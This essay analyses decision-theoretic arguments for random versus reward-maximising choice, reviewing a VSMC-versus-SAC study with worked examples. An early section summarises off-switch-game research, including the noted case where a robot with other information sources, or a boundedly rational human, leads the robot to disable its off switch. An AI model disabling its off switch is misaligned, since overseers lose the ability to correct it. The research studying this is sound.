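The bound applies to an agent that draws a policy and keeps it for the whole episode. If the commuter draws again at the jam, her expected loss rises from 0.54 to 0.72 minutes. In other problems, drawing again can raise the expected loss above the entropy.

Under random utility, the difference between the entropy and the loss, log Z − J(π*), is the amount an agent would gain over following the best policy if it could see its own noise terms before choosing. The commuter would gain 0.63 minutes. Adding the 0.54 minutes she loses by sampling blindly gives the entropy, apart from rounding. She has more to gain from finding out what she wants when the posterior is widely spread.

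### Asking someone who knows

Suppose a navigation program picks the commuter's road and has the same 60/40 uncertainty about how much she likes the view. For her, the hill road is either one minute worse than the river road (60%) or three minutes better (40%). Always sending her over the hill gains 0.6 minutes on average, while drawing a hypothesis each morning and acting on it gains 0.24. If she knows her own taste and the program lets her decide, she takes the hill road only when she likes the view, and the average gain is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 minutes.

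Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a choice of this kind. A robot considers an action whose value to a human, U, the robot doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can either let it go ahead or switch it off. A rational human who knows U allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without asking, the robot can get at most max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

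E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0)

These are 1.2 and 0.6 for the navigation program, so waiting is worth 0.6 minutes more than following its best guess. The gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even if it is fairly confident in its plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an agent can ignore uncertainty about its rewards only if it cannot learn more about them. The human's decision depends on U, so the agent can learn from it and the condition does not hold. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would amount to choosing at random between acting and switching off. It would be worth a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which is never more than the larger of the two.

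Real people fall somewhere in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, allowing the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the commuter accepts the hill road 95% of the time if she likes the view and 27% of the time if she doesn't. Letting her choose is then worth 0.98 minutes, still more than 0.6. At β = 4 it is worth only 0.55, so the program should send her over the hill without asking. Tolpin and Dobkin treat this same softmax rule as optimal behaviour, but in the off-switch game it makes a person's choices less reliable evidence of what they want.

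When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² E[slope] − |μ| Pr(correction)

The slope is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U. A correction is a human decision against the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is very uncertain and the human's decisions depend closely on U, and less if it strongly favours one option and the human often overrules it. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the child would press the switch for reasons unrelated to safety.

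*The Off-Switch Game* also considers a designer who makes the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. The robot then has more reason to defer but produces less value, and its value drops more sharply when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too unsure always waits and is too inefficient to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utilities from information the human sends about their preferences. If the human is boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain about those utilities, or it will disable the switch.

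Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their result, which assumes that the human's decision is the only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, study those sources and then decide for itself. Uncertainty about preferences gives an agent a reason to seek information, but it gives the agent a reason to defer to a person only when that person is the best available source.

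Sometimes the agent itself is unsure what it values, so it has nobody to ask. London and Mohseni argue that it should then think further before it maximises. They model reflection as splitting an option into more specific versions. For example, the commuter might value "take the hill road" at −21 without having considered whether she would stop at the viewpoint. On reflection, she may value the trip with a stop at −19 and the trip without one at −23. If she considers both versions equally likely when she thinks of the hill road in general, the average is still −21. But she can now choose the trip with a stop, which she values more than the river road.

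They prove that, under broad conditions, such reflection has a strictly positive expected value. The proof assumes that the agent expects its valuation of each option to stay the same on average after reflection, and that it might discover a difference between the versions. The result resembles I. J. Good's classic theorem that free information about the world cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. Thinking takes time, so the commuter should reflect only while the expected gain outweighs the time spent, and then take the road that looks best.

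### Variety as part of what Bob wants

Tolpin and Dobkin would say that this argument begs the question, because it judges Bob's varied breakfasts by rewards that the analyst invented.

The rewards can include a taste for variety, however. For example, eggs might have a reward of 0.41 and porridge 0, with a penalty of 1 whenever Bob repeats yesterday's breakfast. The state then has to include yesterday's breakfast. Eating eggs every day earns −0.59 per day in the long run. Choosing at random each day, with a 60% chance of eggs, earns 0.6 × 0.41 − 0.52 = −0.27, since Bob repeats a dish on 52% of mornings. The optimal policy is to alternate between the dishes, which earns about 0.2. If Bob also finds strict alternation dull, the rewards can depend on more of his recent breakfasts, and a longer cycle may be best.

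Tolpin and Dobkin themselves accept the case for maximising when the uncertainty concerns the world. In one model they discuss, Alice wants to meet Bob and goes to the first of two bars with a probability that reflects how often he is there. They call her reasoning irrational, because if all she wants is to meet Bob and he goes to the first bar more often, "she must always choose the first bar". They criticise a model of pursuit on similar grounds. If Alice wants to avoid Bob and he goes to the first bar 55% of the time, she should always go to the second. She would then avoid him 55% of the time, compared with 50.5% if she guessed his location at random using the same 55/45 odds and went to the other bar.

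Defenders of random choice therefore need a reason to treat uncertain preferences differently from uncertain facts. They argue that a preference is a probability of choosing, with no hidden fact behind it. On that view, there is no correct breakfast for Bob, so the mean-reward theorem doesn't apply to his choice. But Bob isn't uncertain about his preferences either, because there is no hidden fact for him to be uncertain about. This defence therefore gives up the claim that the randomness comes from uncertainty. If there is a fact about what Bob wants, the theorem applies.

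### People who choose to randomise

Some people seem to randomise on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked participants the same questions several times in a row and told them in advance that the questions would repeat. A large majority still gave different answers to the same question. Changing tastes or forgetfulness could hardly explain this.

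Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, give a model that fits such behaviour. A person chooses the probabilities p(a) themselves, to maximise

Σ p(a) u(a) − Σ c(p(a))

where u(a) is the utility of option a and c is a convex cost. The cost makes it unattractive to put all the probability on one option. If c(p) = p log p, the second sum is minus the entropy, and the solution is the softmax rule.

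The mean-reward theorem doesn't apply to such a person, because their objective isn't linear in the probabilities. But they would want to randomise even if they were certain of every utility. The model therefore supports adding entropy to the objective, as entropy-regularised control does. This departs from maximising expected reward, whereas Tolpin presents the policy posterior as a reason for stochastic behaviour "without departing from the expected-reward criterion".

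Caution can connect randomising with uncertain preferences more directly. In *Deliberately Stochastic* (2019), Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues study people who have several possible utility functions and judge each gamble by the one that values it least. Suppose an assistant doesn't know which of two breakfasts Bob likes, and the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Either dish is worth 0 in the worst case, but a fair coin toss between them is worth 0.5 on average whichever he likes, so a cautious assistant strictly prefers the toss.

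The resulting probabilities are unrelated to the policy posterior. Suppose porridge is worth 3 if Bob likes porridge, while eggs are worth 1 if he likes eggs. Under the most cautious mixture, the assistant serves eggs with probability 3/4, because that gives an average reward of 0.75 in both cases. It serves porridge less often because porridge is worth more, and its belief about which dish Bob prefers plays no role. An assistant that averages the rewards, and thinks the two cases equally likely, would serve porridge every day.

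This kind of caution also makes it hard for the assistant to act on the result of the toss. After the coin lands on eggs, eggs are again worth 0 in the worst case and another toss is worth 0.5. So the assistant should keep tossing forever, unless it has a reason to stick with the first result.

### Limited attention and memory

Random choices can also come from a shortage of attention. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay consider a person who doesn't know the values of the options and pays for information about them. The price is λ per unit of entropy removed. The best strategy leads to choice probabilities proportional to

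p₀(a) exp(v(a)/λ)

where v(a) is the true value of option a and p₀(a) is how often the person picks it on average across situations. With two options that look equally good beforehand, λ = 1 and a gap of 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time. This is the softmax probability again, but here the person always takes the option that looks best given what they have learned. Only an observer who knows the true values sees a random mistake.

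This model also avoids the problem of the second bicycle. If the person knows that the two bicycles are identical, adding the second splits the first one's share of p₀ and leaves the pony's probability unchanged. Counting policies equally doesn't make this adjustment.

Attention takes effort, which can explain why a commuter who hasn't worked out the returns sometimes takes the worse road. Cundy and Filan cite a similar account based on limited energy. But this doesn't explain why she should sample once she has worked out the returns, because she has already made the effort and ignoring the result saves none of it. A planner who has only rough estimates of the returns should, by the averaging argument, follow the policy with the highest estimate.

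In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2021) starts from the result that Bayesian decision theory permits randomising essentially only when options tie, and looks for cases where it still helps. The first is almost trivial, since an agent should randomise if the best option it knows of happens to involve doing so. The second is when an agent has limited memory, and Icard emphasises that this applies even if the agent can work out the best course of action without effort.

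Bob's breakfast shows how memory matters. Suppose he dislikes repetition as before but can't remember what he ate yesterday. Eggs every day earn −0.59 per day and porridge every day earns −1. If he has eggs with probability p, he earns

0.41p − (p² + (1 − p)²)

which is highest at p = 0.60, where it equals −0.27. A forgetful Bob should therefore choose at random, and with these numbers he should have eggs on about 60% of mornings. Remembering a single breakfast would let him alternate and earn about 0.2 instead.

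This is an exception to the case for fixed rules, but it doesn't justify sampling from the policy posterior. Without memory, Bob has only two deterministic policies, always eggs and always porridge. Over a week, their returns differ by 7 × 0.41 = 2.87, so the policy posterior gives eggs a probability of 0.95. Over a month, that probability is practically 1. The posterior moves towards a fixed breakfast just when variety is worth having, because it scores each deterministic policy separately and leaves out the value of mixing them. To find the best random policy, Bob has to maximise over probabilities directly.

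Another reason to randomise is that an opponent may predict the agent's choices. Tolpin and Dobkin simulate Bob chasing Alice while she tries to avoid him, each choosing between two bars by reasoning about the other's reasoning. Their choice probabilities settle as they reason further ahead if their feelings are mild, but if their feelings are strong, each extra step sends them towards the other bar with growing confidence. An opponent who reasons far enough can exploit that.

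In game theory, a player chooses probabilities that leave the opponent nothing to exploit. If Bob gains twice as much from finding Alice at the first bar as at the second, she should go to the first bar a third of the time, so that he does equally well at either. Her probabilities therefore depend on Bob's rewards. In a planning problem with fixed dynamics, the environment doesn't respond to how predictable the agent is.

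## Computing the policy posterior and testing it against an entropy-regularised agent

The commuter can work out her policy posterior by hand because she has only four policies. A grid of 16 cells with four moves in each has 4¹⁶ policies, more than four billion. For problems of this size, Tolpin approximates the posterior with a particle method called variational sequential Monte Carlo (VSMC). He then compares the resulting behaviour with that of SAC, which maximises reward plus entropy.

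### One sweep of the algorithm

Sequential Monte Carlo follows N candidates, called *particles*, through a problem step by step, and copies the promising ones. In Tolpin's version a particle is a partial policy: a current state, plus a record of the action chosen in each state visited so far. New actions come from a *proposal*, q(a|s), a set of action probabilities that the algorithm trains. All particles start in the initial state, and every step of a sweep has four parts:

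1. Each particle that is in a new state draws an action from q and records it.
2. The simulator gives the next state and the reward.
3. The particle receives the weight exp(R) × (1/|A|) / q(a|s), where |A| is the number of actions.
4. The algorithm *resamples*: it draws N particles from the current N, with probabilities proportional to their weights, so heavy particles get copies and light ones tend to disappear.

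The fraction in the weight corrects for the proposal q. If q picks an action twice as often as uniform sampling would, the fraction halves the weight of each particle with that action.

Without resampling, a single particle ends up with nearly all the weight when the sequence is long, as *Variational Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Linderman and colleagues, 2017) shows, and the computation for the other particles is wasted. Tolpin's program resamples only when the effective sample size falls below N/2, where N is the number of particles. The effective sample size is one divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights, so it is N when the weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight.

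With few particles, resampling can also eliminate policies based on their early rewards alone. The first step counts only the 12 minutes to the bridge for the river road, but all 21 minutes for the hill road. After that step, a river particle weighs e⁹, or about 8,100, times as much as a hill particle. Resampling at that point removes nearly all the hill particles before the time spent at the bridge is counted.

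At the end of the sweep, the algorithm multiplies together each step's average weight to get Ẑ, an estimate of the policy posterior's constant Z, which statisticians call the *evidence*. Training adjusts q to make log Ẑ as large as possible on average. In ordinary VSMC, the average of log Ẑ cannot exceed the true log Z, so a higher average means a better approximation. Naesseth and colleagues tested this on a model with a known log-evidence of −236.9. Their trained proposal reached −237.8, while the most common untrained choice reached −6,701.

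Tolpin's program multiplies the gradient of log q for each newly drawn action by the log-evidence from that step onwards, so actions followed by high evidence become more probable. The program omits the part of the exact gradient that describes how changes in q affect which particles are copied. This is common, but *Differentiable Systematic Resampling for Variational Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that it biases the gradient. Naesseth and colleagues found that omitting the term sped up training and made very little difference to the final result, but their tests used continuous variables, not discrete actions.

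### One action per state

Standard VSMC would draw a new action on every visit to a state, so a particle could turn left at a junction the first time and right the second. It would then no longer represent a deterministic policy. In Tolpin's version, a particle that returns to a state reuses its recorded action, and the weight for that visit is just exp(R) because no new action is drawn. When Tolpin switched this rule off in a grid world, the learned action probabilities became more spread out.

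### One set of outcomes for all particles

Chance causes a harder problem, because the policy posterior exponentiates a policy's *average* return, while a sweep simulates only one run per particle. Yang (2026) faces the same difficulty in *Tempered Sequential Monte Carlo for Trajectory and Policy Optimization with Differentiable Dynamics* when sampling controllers from a similar exponential distribution, because an unbiased estimate of the average cost does not generally give an unbiased estimate of its exponential.

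The earlier example offered a choice between a sure reward of 6 and a gamble that yields 10 or nothing. If every particle tosses its own coin, the winners far outweigh the rest, which repeats the error of control as inference. With ten particles, the proposal that maximises the average log-evidence gives the gamble a probability above 0.9, whereas the exact policy posterior gives it only 0.27.

Tolpin's second change makes all particles in a sweep share the same random outcomes. The program keeps a table of outcomes, indexed by the state, the action and the number of times the particle has taken that action there. The first particle to need an entry generates it and the others reuse it, so the gamble has the same result for every particle in a sweep. *PEGASUS* (2013), an older policy-search method, similarly supplies the simulator's random numbers from outside, so that every action has a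 fixed result.

Tolpin makes this change so that weights reflect differences between policies and not the simulator's noise. The change removes much of the optimism, because a lucky toss now raises the evidence in only one sweep, and training averages the log evidence over many sweeps.

Sharing does not fully solve the problem, however. Each sweep still weights the particles against each other on a single set of outcomes, and the gamble is the better choice in half of the sweeps. A ten-particle proposal does best when it nearly always includes some particles of each kind, so in this example its optimum gives the sure reward a probability of about one half. A one-particle proposal would match the exact posterior's 0.73, because a lone particle is not weighted against others and the log of its weight depends on the reward itself, not on an exponential.

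The discrepancy grows with the size of the rewards. If we divide all rewards by five, the exact probability of the sure reward is 0.55 and the ten-particle optimum is nearly the same. If we multiply them by five, the exact probability is 0.993 but the ten-particle optimum is still about one half.

Averaging several runs of the same policy before exponentiating would reduce the overvaluation of the gamble. The gamble looks as good as a guaranteed 9.3 with one run per particle, 6.2 with ten runs and 5.1 with a hundred, approaching its true average of 5. One of Yang's two approaches works this way, replacing the average over possible starting states with the average over a fixed batch. Averaging more runs requires proportionally more simulation.

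### What the trained proposal represents

When a proposal is trained with several particles, Naesseth and colleagues draw from the fitted distribution by running a whole sweep and picking one particle according to its final weight. The fitted distribution is the proposal itself only when the number of particles, N, is 1. Tolpin trains with ten particles but has the agent act directly from the proposal, q. Adding particles would not necessarily improve q. *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (2018) found that more particles bring the evidence estimate closer to the truth but weaken the proposal's training signal relative to its noise.

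A second gap between q and the marginal action rule, p*, follows from the published pseudocode, even for a single particle. A particle draws an action only for states it reaches, and only those actions affect its weight. Particles that take the hill road therefore give the proposal no information about the jam. If a particle waits at the jam, the full ten minutes count towards its weight, whereas the policy posterior counts only a fifth of them.

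With one particle, training maximises

E[ total reward + Σ ( H(q(·|s)) − log|A| ) ]

where the sum runs over the states the particle visits, counting each once. This is very close to the objective of entropy-regularised control. For the commuter, the three methods compare as follows.

| | River road at home | Detour at the jam |
|---|---|---|
| Exact marginal action rule, p* | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Proposal trained with one particle | 0.70 | 0.99995 |
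| Entropy-regularised control, α = 1 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |

Two differences from entropy-regularised control remain. Repeat visits to a state add no entropy, and the objective subtracts log|A| for each new state. Entropy never exceeds log|A|, so an additional decision can only lower the particle's score, whereas SAC gives a bonus for it. An experiment comparing VSMC with SAC therefore partly compares a small penalty with a small bonus for each further decision.

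### The comparison with SAC

In the August 2026 revision, Tolpin trained each proposal for 50,000 sweeps with 10 particles, and SAC for 1,000,000 steps with α = 1 unless stated otherwise. Each method had 25 training runs, each evaluated on 10,000 trajectories. The simulation budgets are not matched. In a grid world with 20-step episodes, 50,000 sweeps involve up to ten million particle moves, although shared outcomes reduce the number of simulator calls. Tolpin reads the results as a comparison of objectives and explicitly does not claim that VSMC earns more reward in general. All results come from Tolpin's own runs.

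The grid worlds have 4 × 4 cells. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips to one side. The reward is −0.1 for each move, −1 for gravel, −5 for a swamp and 5 for the goal. The agent stops moving once it reaches a swamp or the goal. When gravel fills two opposite corners, the VSMC agent mostly keeps to the diagonal between start and goal. When gravel fills the centre, it uses routes along both edges, whereas a planner that returned one best policy would use only one of them.

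VSMC and SAC had similar distributions of returns, but the SAC agent moved towards the outer walls more often. Pushing against a wall usually leaves the agent where it was, with a penalty of 0.1. The SAC agent then chooses again among four moves, with an entropy bonus of up to log 4 = 1.39. Under a deterministic policy, an agent that pushes against a wall keeps pushing until it slips sideways. Away from the corners, this takes five steps on average. Tolpin's explanation fits the observed behaviour most clearly here.

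Tolpin tested shared outcomes on a more slippery grid, where the agent slips on half of its moves. The agent starts directly below a swamp, with the goal diagonally up and to the right. The shortest route starts with a move right, but if slips are equally likely to either side, that move lands the agent in the swamp a quarter of the time. Moving down is safer. The proposal trained with shared outcomes mostly moved down, while the one trained with independent outcomes frequently moved right, as though it could count on not slipping.

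### Blackjack

In blackjack, the player draws cards to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The best policy is known, so the table shows how far each method falls short of it. The ± figures are from Tolpin.

| Method | Expected return | Loss | Draw | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSMC | −0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| VSMC, rewards × 10 | −0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
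| VSMC, rewards × 100 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| SAC, α = 1 | −0.32 ± 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| SAC, α = 0.1 | −0.15 ± 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| SAC, α = 0.01 | −0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Optimal policy | −0.06 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

At the default settings, VSMC loses much less than SAC. With rewards multiplied by ten, which corresponds to α = 0.1, the two methods are nearly equal, at −0.14 and −0.15. At the next setting, SAC is slightly ahead, but the difference is within the quoted spread. The February version has no runs with larger rewards, so it shows VSMC's advantage at the default settings but not how quickly that advantage disappears as rewards grow.

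Exact sampling from p* would do worse than VSMC's return of −0.19. Changing the action in one state changes a policy's expected return by at most 2 times the frequency of that state, and each combination of the player's total and the dealer's visible card comes up in fewer than one hand in ten. The log-odds between drawing and stopping are therefore below 0.2 in every state, so p* never gives either action a probability above 0.55. This is almost random play, and a player who tosses a fair coin at each decision loses about 0.40 per hand. The trained agent does better because its proposal learns from the full loss caused by a mistake in the states it reaches.

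The gap between VSMC and SAC may come largely from how each treats extra decisions. Drawing a card usually leads to another choice, which can give SAC an entropy bonus of up to log 2 = 0.69, a large amount relative to a stake of 1. In a rough calculation that ignores the dealer's visible card, entropy-regularised control draws another card on a total of 12 62% of the time, compared with 48% for a one-particle VSMC proposal. SAC should therefore go over 21 more often.

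VSMC's low rate of draws also fits this account. The dealer always either finishes between 17 and 21 or goes over 21, so a player who stops on 16 or less cannot tie.

### Triangle Tireworld

In Triangle Tireworld, an agent drives through a triangular road network where each move risks a flat tyre. Some locations have a spare, and an agent that gets a flat without one is stuck for good. Reaching the goal earns the agent 10, getting stuck costs it 10, and every step costs 0.1. The safe route is longer than the risky one. The August revision gives these expected returns in the original units.

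| Instance | VSMC | VSMC, trained on rewards × 0.2 | SAC, α = 1 | SAC, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | 1.07 | 1.27 | −0.26 |
| 4 | −4.51 | −1.64 | −1.90 | −7.25 |
| 7 | −2.91 | −1.04 | −1.35 | −7.49 |
| 10 | −6.14 | −5.02 | −5.27 | −8.83 |

With the original rewards, VSMC does worse than SAC at α = 1 on all four instances. It catches up after Tolpin divides the rewards by five, and on instance 1 its chance of reaching the goal rises from 47% to 57%. Tolpin explains that large rewards make the posterior highly peaked, which leads to low and variable returns.

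A peaked posterior cannot have that effect by itself. Multiply all rewards by β, so that P(π) is proportional to exp(βJ(π)), and let E_β[J] be the expected return, in the original units, of a policy drawn from this distribution. Writing it out and differentiating gives

E_β[J] = Σ J(π) exp(βJ(π)) / Σ exp(βJ(π))

dE_β[J]/dβ = E_β[J²] − (E_β[J])² = Var_β(J)

A variance is never negative, so larger rewards cannot lower the expected return of a drawn policy. An agent that sampled a policy exactly and kept to it would do at least as well with the original rewards as with one fifth of them. But the results were better with the reduced rewards on every instance.

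One possible cause is that Tolpin's agent picks a new action at every step instead of keeping to one drawn policy. For p*, this can reverse the effect of larger rewards. On the river road with ten junctions, a commuter who draws one policy per trip takes 21.0 minutes on average, and 20.5 if all rewards are seven times as large. If she draws a new policy at every decision, the larger rewards raise her average from 21.1 to 23.0 minutes. They lead her to take the river road about half the time, but the other half of the posterior is hill policies, which are no better than a coin toss at the junctions.

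That mechanism probably doesn't explain the Tireworld results, since hill particles don't affect what a VSMC proposal learns about the junctions. Approximation error is a more likely cause. When the reward for reaching the goal is 20 units higher than for getting stuck, a particle that happens to avoid a flat outweighs a stuck one by a factor of about e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Ten particles then act like one, and a risky road looks excellent in every sweep where it has no flat. Dividing the rewards by five reduces the factor to about 55.

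SAC's results also suggest that training failed. Under entropy-regularised control, lowering α can't reduce the expected return of the best policy either, because the objective then gives up less reward for entropy. Yet SAC, which doesn't draw policies, did far worse at α = 0.2 than at α = 1. Both learners seem to commit to a poor route too early when rewards are large relative to the pressure to keep trying alternatives. Yang's sampler addresses a similar problem by starting from a nearly flat distribution and sharpening it gradually, so that the weights never become too uneven at once.

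Tolpin describes the SAC runs with α = 0.2 as equivalent to dividing VSMC's rewards by five, but they correspond to multiplying those rewards by five. Dividing the rewards by five corresponds to raising α to 5, which is not in the table.

The two versions of the paper also report different numbers. On instance 1, the return of VSMC with scaled rewards is 1.25 in the February version and 1.07 in the August version. With the original rewards, the mean is −0.80 in both, but the reported spread falls from 2.38 to 0.52. The February version doesn't include SAC at α = 0.2. VSMC's return recovers in both versions when the rewards are scaled down, but small differences between scaled VSMC and SAC are too uncertain to interpret.

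### Academic Advising

Academic Advising models a student who picks courses each semester and passes each one with some probability. The penalty is 1 for taking a course, 2 for retaking one, and another 5 for every semester before graduation. Tolpin used instances with 10 to 30 courses. Both methods found policies with a reasonable chance of graduating on the first three instances only. On harder ones, results varied widely between runs, or the agent learned to keep each semester's penalty low and never graduated.

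| Instance | VSMC, mean | SAC, mean | VSMC, 5th to 95th percentile | SAC, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −65.3 | −48.6 | −141 to −20 | −84 to −25 |
| 2 | −98.5 | −106.7 | −184 to −45 | −185 to −53 |
| 3 | −86.7 | −84.4 | −174 to −33 | −148 to −39 |

Tolpin emphasises that the means are often comparable while VSMC's returns have heavier tails. This describes instance 3 well. On instance 1, VSMC is about 17 units worse on average, so its long lower tail partly reflects its poorer overall performance. On instance 2, the bad outcomes are about equally bad for both methods, and VSMC's best outcomes are better.

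Tolpin attributes the heavier tails to how the two objectives deal with uncertain trajectories, but poor training might also explain them. Returns here differ by tens of units, a larger range than the one where VSMC trained poorly in Tireworld. Tolpin reports no runs with scaled-down rewards for this problem. If the tails shrank in such runs, that would suggest they came from training rather than the objective.

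## How reward size sets the amount of randomness

Tolpin claims that an agent's behaviour is diffuse when rewards differ little and nearly fixed when they differ a lot. Tolpin's experiments test a trained approximation of the policy posterior, and errors in the approximation also affect how random the behaviour is. The exact posterior gives a cleaner test because it doesn't have these errors.

With two policies, the choice becomes less random as the gap between their returns grows. If one policy's return is higher by Δ, the probability of sampling it is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is 0.525 for a gap of 0.1, 0.731 for a gap of 1 and 0.993 for a gap of 5. To be sampled with probability p, the better policy must have a return higher by Δ = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%.

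In longer problems, a gap of 5 can leave an agent choosing almost at random. The worked numbers below follow from the formula for P(π) and are not Tolpin's.

### One good policy among many

Suppose an agent has to make ten choices in a row, each between two options. It earns 5 if all ten are right, and the first mistake ends the episode with nothing. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies, one has a return of 5 and the other 1,023 have a return of 0. The good policy's probability is

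e⁵/(e⁵ + 1,023) = 148/1,171 = 0.13

Half of all policies, the good one and 511 others, start with the right choice. The first choice is therefore right with probability (148 + 511)/1,171 = 0.56.

| Reward for success | A single choice is right | The first of ten choices is right | Probability of the one good policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.501 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.563 | 0.127 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.758 | 0.517 |
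| 10 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.956 |

Tolpin writes that policies with substantially lower returns are "exponentially suppressed". This is true of each policy separately, but the number of policies also grows exponentially with the number of states. Ten states with two actions each give 1,024 policies, so one good policy is more probable than all the others together only if its return exceeds theirs by more than ln 1,023, or about 6.9. Each additional two-action state raises this threshold by about 0.69.

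In the random utility model, the number of bad policies matters because each policy gets its own Gumbel noise. The largest of the 1,023 bad policies' standard Gumbel draws is 7.5 on average. The good policy starts 5 units ahead, but its single draw averages only 0.58, so a bad policy usually has the highest total.

The number of choices has no such effect when rewards add up. Suppose each of the ten choices earns 0.5 if it is right, regardless of the others. The most the agent can earn is again 5, but exp J is now a product of ten factors, and the other nine cancel in the probability of any one choice. Each choice is right with probability 0.62. To get the first choice right 99% of the time, the agent needs a total reward of 46 if the reward comes in ten separate pieces, but only 10.8 if it is all or nothing. The agent's randomness therefore depends on how the reward is divided among the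 choices as well as on the total.

Entropy-regularised control with α = 1 gets the first choice right 99.4% of the time in the all-or-nothing problem. It weighs possible episodes, and there are only eleven because a mistake ends the episode. If the agent had to make all ten choices even after a mistake, there would be 1,024 possible episodes, and entropy-regularised control would also get the first choice right only 56% of the time.

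### States the agent rarely reaches

Now suppose the agent reaches a state in one episode out of ten, by chance alone, and one of the two actions there is worth 5 more than the other. Two policies that differ only in this action have expected returns that differ by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the marginal action rule gives the better action a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.62. Entropy-regularised control gives it 0.993, because the soft Bellman equation uses the full difference of 5 between the actions' values in that state. If the agent reached the state in one episode out of a hundred, the policy posterior would give the better action a probability of 0.51, but entropy-regularised control would still give it 0.993.

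This can matter a lot in emergencies. Suppose a driver's brakes fail on one trip in a thousand, and using the handbrake is then 1,000 units better than not using it. A policy of using the handbrake when the brakes fail raises the expected return per trip by 1, so a driver who follows p* uses it in that situation with probability 0.73.

An agent that maximises expected return averages over the same rare event but doesn't have this problem, because a gap of 0.5 leads it to the same action as a gap of 5. The averaging does harm only when an agent's action probabilities depend on the size of the gap.

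The agent can avoid the effect by replanning in each state it reaches. It computes each policy's expected return from the current state, J_s(π), and samples an action from the distribution proportional to exp J_s(π). The agent is now certain to be in that state, so the gap of 5 counts in full, and the better action has probability 0.993.

At the jam, waiting takes the commuter ten minutes longer than the detour, so after replanning she takes the detour with probability 0.99995 instead of 0.73. The hill policies no longer move this probability towards one half, because replanning scores every policy by what it prescribes from the jam onwards.

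Replanning doesn't remove the effect of having many alternatives. At the first of the ten choices, the agent considers the same 1,024 policies as before and chooses correctly with probability 0.56. This probability rises as fewer choices remain, reaching 0.91 with five left and 0.993 at the last one.

An agent that replans could also take its future replanning into account. It would almost certainly get the last choice right, so the expected return from reaching that choice is 4.97. Working backwards, it would get the first choice right with probability 0.99. Bad continuations no longer have much effect, because the agent assigns them low probability. But this agent is applying a softmax rule in each state to the returns it expects from its own later behaviour, and is no longer sampling from a distribution over whole policies.

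Tolpin's trained proposal, q, does not necessarily have this problem with rare states, because it learns from the full 5 units in the sweeps that reach the state. In this example, the best one-particle proposal takes the better action with probability 0.993.

The same kind of proposal also has the problem that arises when there are many alternatives. Its objective subtracts log 2 for each new binary choice, which offsets the reward for carrying on. The best one-particle proposal gets the first of the ten choices right with probability 0.56. Because Tolpin's agents act according to q, the experiments don't show how p* would behave in rarely visited states.

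### The unit of reward

In standard planning, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant has no effect, because the same policy still has the highest expected return. The same is true of utilities in the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, which derives them from choices between gambles. Suppose the commuter is indifferent between a certain trip of 21 minutes and a gamble with a 90% chance of 20 minutes and a 10% chance of 30. The loss in utility from 20 to 21 minutes is then a tenth of the loss from 20 to 30. Her choices can determine every such ratio, but not whether the smaller loss is one unit or sixty.

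The policy posterior depends on this number. If the hill road takes one minute longer than the river road and the commuter has no other decisions to make, she takes the river road with probability 0.731 when she measures travel time in minutes and 0.504 when she measures it in hours. When she measures it in seconds, she takes the hill road with probability less than one in 10²⁶.

Tolpin accepts this difference from ordinary planning because, in Tolpin's view, the reward scale expresses how sharply the agent distinguishes among outcomes. This position is consistent, but someone has to set the scale, which standard planning doesn't require.

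The designer of a reward function is the obvious person to choose the size of its rewards, but most existing reward functions were written for agents that maximise. A designer who chose +1 and −1 for winning and losing at blackjack had no reason to prefer those numbers to +10 and −10, so their size doesn't indicate how certain anyone is of wanting to win.

The same difficulty arises in a sailing problem that Tolpin and Dobkin use as a test case. A boat has to cross a lake, and the cost of each leg depends on the wind: 1 for sailing directly away from the wind and 4 for sailing upwind. Tolpin and Dobkin treat the negative of each cost as the log probability that the boat would take that leg if it had no destination. A leg directly away from the wind is then e³, or about 20, times as probable as an upwind leg. But the costs come from a well-known planning benchmark, not from observations of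 sailors. Doubling every cost would leave the best routes unchanged but raise the ratio to about 400.

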